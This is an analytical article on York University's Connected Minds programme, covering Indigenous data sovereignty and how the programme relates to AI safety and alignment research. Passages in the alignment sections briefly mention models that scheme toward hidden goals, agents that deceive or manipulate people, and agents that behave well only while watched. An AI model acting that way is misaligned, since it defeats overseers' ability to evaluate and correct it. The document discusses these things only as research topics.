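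The bill would also let organisations submit codes of practice and certification programmes for official approval, and a company complying with an approved certification programme could not receive a penalty. As part of their industry work, Connected Minds and CIGI could help write a certification programme for brain data. If it were strict, it would protect people before most companies had thought about the problem. Connected Minds has industry partners, so it would matter who wrote the programme, because a lax one would mainly protect the companies.

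### When one person's consent is not enough

Indigenous data sovereignty starts from a community's rights over its data rather than from individual consent, the main test in privacy law. For example, a young woman might record her grandmother telling a traditional story and upload it to an AI company's website. Even if both women consented, if the story belongs to their community, they also needed the community's agreement to share it.

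The difference also matters for statistics. Bill C-36 would not apply to anonymised information. If a researcher removed every name from the health records of a small First Nation and published its rate of epilepsy, individual members might have no privacy complaint, but the community could still face stigma or higher insurance costs. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the community would have a say before publication, because the data are about the community even when they don't identify any of its members.

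A careful study needs permission from both the community and the person whose brain is recorded. A council shouldn't be able to hand over someone's brain recordings because it supports a research project. Who speaks for the community remains an open question, particularly for people who live away from it or disagree with its leaders. At Connected Minds, the Indigenous Advisory Circle can stop a project at the funding stage, but each project still has to settle who makes decisions after that.

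### OCAP in a virtual world

First Nations in Canada have principles for governing their data, known as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Connected Minds says these principles guide Biskaabiiyaang, a virtual world where players go on quests and hear stories rooted in Anishinaabe teachings. The team also studies how the experience affects memory, social connection and thinking, so the project has to look after both cultural knowledge and information about the players. The programme's description does not explain how the project applies each principle, but we can infer roughly what each would require.

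Ownership means that a community owns its knowledge and data collectively, much as a person owns their personal information. Under Canadian copyright law, however, whoever makes a sound recording generally owns the copyright in it, and an old story may have no author whom the law would recognise. If university staff recorded an Elder for one of the quests, the university could end up owning the rights in the recording unless a contract gave them to the community.

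Control covers decisions from the first design to the last publication. Anishinaabe governors would decide which teachings belong in a game and which are only for certain people or seasons. They would also need the power to refuse a study of the players, even one a university ethics board had approved.

The community must also have access, meaning that it can see its own data wherever they are stored and decide who else can. For example, a teacher at the Nokiiwin Tribal Council, which works on the project, shouldn't have to ask York's permission to see whether the language lessons are working.

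Possession means physical control of the data, which helps make the rest enforceable. Virtual worlds often run on rented servers. If Biskaabiiyaang's files were on a York account or with an American cloud company, the community could own everything on paper and still lose it in a dispute. A good test is whether the community could take the recordings, player data and software and keep the world running without York if the partners fell out.

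### What AI adds

In 2026 Daisy Peter-Paul and Julianna Peter-Paul led a Connected Minds workshop on data sovereignty that drew on the teachings of the Wabanaki, a group of Indigenous nations in what is now eastern Canada and the northeastern United States. The programme's account of the workshop, *Data as Relation* (2026), describes data as part of a community's relationships and responsibilities. On this view, having access to information doesn't make it free to use. The speakers extended the idea to cybersecurity, which they took to include passwords and networks as well as respect for community knowledge.

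Outside institutions have long taken Indigenous knowledge. According to the account, AI systems differ because they can collect, interpret and reproduce it on a far larger scale, often without any sign of where it came from or what it means to the people it belongs to. The account is brief and reports no research findings.

This makes OCAP particularly hard to apply. A community can demand the return of a tape or the deletion of a file, but once a company has trained a model on the recording, there may be no separate file to give back, and removing what the model learned is difficult. The company therefore has to get the community's permission before training, because withdrawing permission later may achieve very little.

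A model can also produce new material that sounds right but is wrong. In a language with few fluent speakers, an invented word or a garbled story could end up in lessons, and many learners would not be able to tell. Biskaabiiyaang faces this risk both from models built by others and from its own possible use of AI. Its recordings would be valuable to anyone building a language model for Anishinaabemowin, the Anishinaabe language. If its own team uses AI to generate speech or stories, fluent speakers will have to check the output before learners hear it.

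## How the work relates to AI safety and alignment

Outside Connected Minds, much of the research on harm from AI is called AI safety or AI alignment. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, divides this harm into intentional misuse and accidents. It lists badly specified goals, operators' mistakes and bias in the system as causes of accidents. By that definition, a hospital model that misses illness more often in some groups of patients is a safety problem, and Connected Minds already supports safety research.

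AI alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers have to write down an objective that captures what they want (outer alignment), and the system has to learn that objective rather than a different one that happened to score well in training (inner alignment).

Funders use "alignment" more loosely. The Government of Canada (2025) describes a field that makes advanced systems reliable and beneficial, "without unintended or harmful actions". CIFAR refers to consistency with human interests and values, which can differ from what a developer intends. For example, if a landlord wants software that turns away tenants from one neighbourhood, a model that does so matches the landlord's intentions but conflicts with human values.

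### Different questions

| | Connected Minds | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed? | Especially Indigenous peoples and other disadvantaged groups | Potentially everyone |
| By what? | New technologies entering an unequal society | Capable systems pursuing the wrong goals |
| How soon? | Mostly now | Mostly later, with some signs already |
| Who should act? | Researchers, communities, companies and lawmakers together | AI developers and technical researchers, with governments |

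This comparison's account of the programme comes largely from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *York University*, which describes plans to produce technologies, policies and regulations and to prioritise projects that benefit disadvantaged groups. Connected Minds also wants to predict disruption, so the difference in timing is smaller than it looks. Some alignment researchers also study groups of interacting AI agents, which is close to the programme's idea of a techno-social collective.

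The difference is clearer in the qualities that members want from AI. James Elder co-heads York's Centre for AI & Society, one of the programme's founding research units. He told York University that the centre's research focuses on systems that are "fair, explainable, reliable and trusted". Seyyed-Kalantari listed fairness, robustness, accountability, security, transparency and privacy in York University's *Connected Minds researcher explores AI’s future at top conference* (2024).

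Robustness and security overlap with AI safety, since they include resistance to malicious attacks. But neither list covers whether a model will stay within its instructions when it acts on its own. That gap was understandable in early 2024, when people mostly used language models to produce text, but it is bigger now that the models also act on the web.

### Does anyone in the programme work on alignment?

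Connected Minds does not appear to fund research on alignment, loss of control or the dangerous abilities of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. None of the five team grants it announced in 2025 covers these topics. Neither do the eight second-round seed grants, which the Canada First Research Excellence Fund supports, or the seven grants in the 2026 round, *Supporting Research That Moves Us Forward*.

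Seyyed-Kalantari's seed grant for testing the fairness of language models comes closest to frontier evaluation, but such tests would not show whether a model deceives its users or can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Connected Minds' *Members* gives each member's research interests, and nobody lists alignment in the April 2025 version. This is good evidence about the programme's priorities but weaker evidence about what every member has written, since a member could have published on alignment without listing it and others have joined since.

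One member, York law professor Jonathon Penney, does list AI safety. According to Osgoode Hall Law School's page *Jonathon Penney*, a paper on the legal risks of adversarial attacks on generative AI, which use inputs designed to make a model fail, won an award at a 2024 workshop. The Berkman Klein Center lists an earlier piece by Penney, from 2020, on how security testing of a working system could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This matters for frontier models because outsiders often find flaws by attacking them, and a researcher who fears prosecution may not try. Penney studies the law around evaluation rather than evaluation itself.

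Other members have skills that alignment researchers could use. Ruth Urner studies robustness to adversarial attacks, and Melissa Greeff studies safe control of flying robots that learn. Alvine Belle works on system assurance, in which engineers build safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

One funded project also raises a small alignment problem. Hossein Kassiri's 2026 seed grant supports a brain implant that learns how a patient responds to stimulation and adjusts the treatment by itself. It chooses what to do next by running quick simulations on a "digital twin", a computer model of the patient's brain. If the implant were designed only to reduce seizures, it might settle on stimulation that prevents them but impairs the patient's memory. The team plans built-in safety mechanisms and clinical oversight. The best test of these safeguards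 will be whether they catch harms that the implant's objective leaves out.

Not every AI programme should be expected to study alignment, and other researchers in Toronto already study it. *Who We Are*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, includes Roger Grosse, an AI safety specialist, and David Duvenaud, who spent a sabbatical on the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. Still, Connected Minds has the right mix of people for some alignment work. CIFAR describes an alignment project in which Gillian Hadfield draws on economics, cognitive science and political science to improve how AI agents reason about norms. That project would fit easily into Connected Minds' three pillars.

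### What RISE pays for

The programme's latest competition points the same way. On 5 October 2026, Connected Minds launched the RISE seed grants with IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium that the same federal fund supports. As IVADO (2026) explains, each proposal must bring together researchers from both networks and choose one of two streams:

- Neuro-AI covers AI inspired by the brain, models built on neural data, and systems that learn from human thinking and interact with it.
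- AI ethics covers the ethical, social and governance side of AI, including fairness, transparency, accessibility, reducing bias, and responsible development and deployment.

The partners will fund up to three projects at up to $125,000 each for one year. Each stream gets one, and the third can come from either but must deal substantially with Indigenous realities or have an Indigenous researcher among its leaders. Letters of intent were due on 9 November, invitations to submit full applications go out on 14 December, and the partners will announce the winners on 15 March 2027.

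The ethics stream's description does not mention alignment, loss of control or frontier models. The topics it lists are only examples, and "responsible development" could be read broadly enough to include an alignment project. But such a project would compete for one or at most two grants against proposals on subjects the call names.

The lack of an alignment stream in the two networks' competition is more telling because IVADO was already funding a research cluster on AI safety and alignment when they designed it. IVADO (2024) named Yoshua Bengio, Chris Pal and Dhanya Sridhar as leaders of the cluster, which is one of ten. IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists projects to find weaknesses in AI agents that use the web, make models' explanations of themselves more accurate, and replicate experiments on "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden goals. IVADO has a separate cluster for ethics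 and Indigenous engagement.

The simplest explanation is that the partners picked subjects in which both have plenty of researchers. This suits a small competition and divides the work between two programmes that share a funder, but it also gives Connected Minds' lawyers and social scientists less reason to meet Montréal's alignment researchers.

Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four new Canadian alignment projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year. A RISE grant is smaller than these awards, but large enough to hire people and run a study.

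IVADO may be changing course. In June, IVADO (2026) issued a call for research clusters to run from 2027 to 2030, offering up to $20 million. The call lists "Security" among IVADO's ten current themes, with no mention of alignment. The apparent change may only be a translation problem, since the French *sécurité* means both safety and security.

### Where Rini and Birch see the danger

Two York members study risks that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Connected Minds did not fund either of the academic papers described here, because both appeared before it began.

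Regina Rini is a philosopher who holds a Canada Research Chair, according to York University's *Regina Rini*. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Rini argued that recordings settle particular disputes and also keep people honest even when nobody plays them back. A minister describing a private meeting has a reason to tell the truth if someone in the room might have recorded it. Deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI, weaken that reason because the minister can dismiss a real recording as a fake.

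For Rini, therefore, the risk is to the evidence that a society shares. The harm could reach people who have never seen a deepfake, because it affects how far they can trust what others tell them. The argument is philosophical, and it would take other research to show how much people's honesty has changed. In AI safety terms, the danger is misuse, because the software that makes a deepfake does what its user wants.

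Rini's essay *Raising Good Robots* (2017) is closer to alignment. It considers whether people could teach machines morality roughly as parents teach children. The idea is attractive, but children grow up to disagree with their parents, and a company might not want similar disagreement from software that can access its bank account.

Kean Birch, a research-enhanced hire who directs York's Institute for Technoscience & Society, looks for the risk in how technology companies make money. In *Data as Asset?* (2021), Birch, Cochrane and Ward found that the largest companies measure users and their engagement and turn those measurements into something investors can value as future income, rather than simply owning people's data. This gives such companies a reason to keep people using their products whether or not the products are good for them. Better alignment could make this worse, since a model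 that faithfully pursued the company's goal would be better at holding people's attention.

Birch has also written about AI as an investment bubble in a *Globe and Mail* article, which the programme's impact report features under the title *The End of the Generative Bubble*. A crash would hurt investors and workers, but it would not show whether the technology is dangerous. Railways kept running after the railway bubbles burst, and an overvalued AI company can still build a powerful system.

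### Is a biased model misaligned?

The argument for counting bias as an alignment failure begins with how a model learns. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples:

average error = sum over groups of (group's share of the data × group's error rate)

Suppose 90 per cent of the training images come from group A and 10 per cent from group B. A change to the model lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point for A and raises it by 8 points for B. The average error rate changes by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1 points, so training favours the change. The developers wanted a tool that works for every patient but trained the model to minimise average error, which is a failure of outer alignment.

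This argument is logically valid, but the chest X-ray research described earlier complicates it. Lotfinia and colleagues found that balancing the training data by race did not help, and much of the racial gap seemed to arise at the cut-off. People choose that cut-off, so a bad choice is not a flaw in the model's objective.

The labels are a better example of bias as an alignment failure. The X-ray models learned to match doctors' reports, including any mistakes in them, while the developers wanted accurate findings about the patient. Not all bias is an alignment failure, though. An EEG cap that cannot get a signal through thick hair has a hardware problem, and calling it misaligned would make the word mean little more than "bad".

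Many alignment researchers would object that even the biased labels fall outside their main concern, which is capable systems that act against their instructions. An X-ray classifier cannot do that, because it only takes an image and returns a score.

IVADO, for example, warns that future AI agents may deceive and manipulate people, and it already sees signs of such behaviour.

The objection is right about the remedies. An X-ray model gives the same image the same score in a test and in a clinic, so an auditor can measure its mistakes and a hospital can correct for them. A capable agent might behave well only while it is watched, and a table of error rates by group would not reveal that.

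This objection relies on too narrow a definition, though, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without defying anyone. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace much of the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems in that paper was keeping a model reliable when conditions differ from its training, an everyday difficulty for medical AI. IVADO's alignment cluster also groups bias and unsafe behaviour in language models under a single research theme.

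### Rivals or partners?

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the two fields became established from the mid-2010s, and safety researchers concentrated on alignment at first. Critics complained that this technical focus drew attention away from social harms, and safety research has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

Some of the bad feeling is about resources. One complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that marginalised people already suffer. A complaint in the other direction is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Both complaints are fair against the weaker work in each field. Seyyed-Kalantari's research answers the charge of vagueness well because it measures unfairness as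 an error rate that anyone can check.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They also give separate figures of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone whose papers mix the two fields. Such people made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers. The study sorted papers by keywords, so a stray term could have put someone in the mixed group by mistake, but the fields are probably less separate than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests.

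In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify the content of 3,536 papers and checked a sample themselves. They classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety. That description is too harsh, because a paper on X-ray bias has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, and leaving it out is not a refusal. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field's approach, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

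Neither study tracked funding, so neither can show that funding one field takes money from the other. This sometimes has to happen when a budget is fixed. For example, IVADO's next clusters will share $20 million, so money that goes to an alignment cluster cannot go to an ethics cluster. The case is weaker for a whole country, because governments can fund both fields, and a grant for one may come from a budget that was never open to the other.

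Roytburg and Miller think the fields complement each other, since one treats alignment as a problem of control and the other as a problem of justice. They go too far in concluding that a truly safe system must also be just, because a government could run an unjust surveillance system that works reliably and follows instructions. A more convincing claim is that each field catches failures the other misses. A fairness test would not catch an agent that ignores its instructions, and better control of agents would not help a patient when a hospital model misreads their X-ray.

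The fields also have a practical reason to cooperate, because they share methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found overlapping work on explaining models' decisions, designing reliable benchmarks and learning what people value. Values were the main area of overlap. About 31 per cent of the 59 papers that seriously connected the fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attack, which leaves room for researchers like Urner, who lists both robustness and fairness as interests.

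Taarof, the Persian code of politeness, already gives Seyyed-Kalantari's lab a good subject for joint work. If an AI assistant offers to book a taxi for an elderly man and takes his polite "no" literally, he is left without a taxi because the assistant misunderstood what he wanted. This is an alignment failure by the strictest definition, and it is also a bias, because the same assistant would have understood someone who speaks more bluntly.
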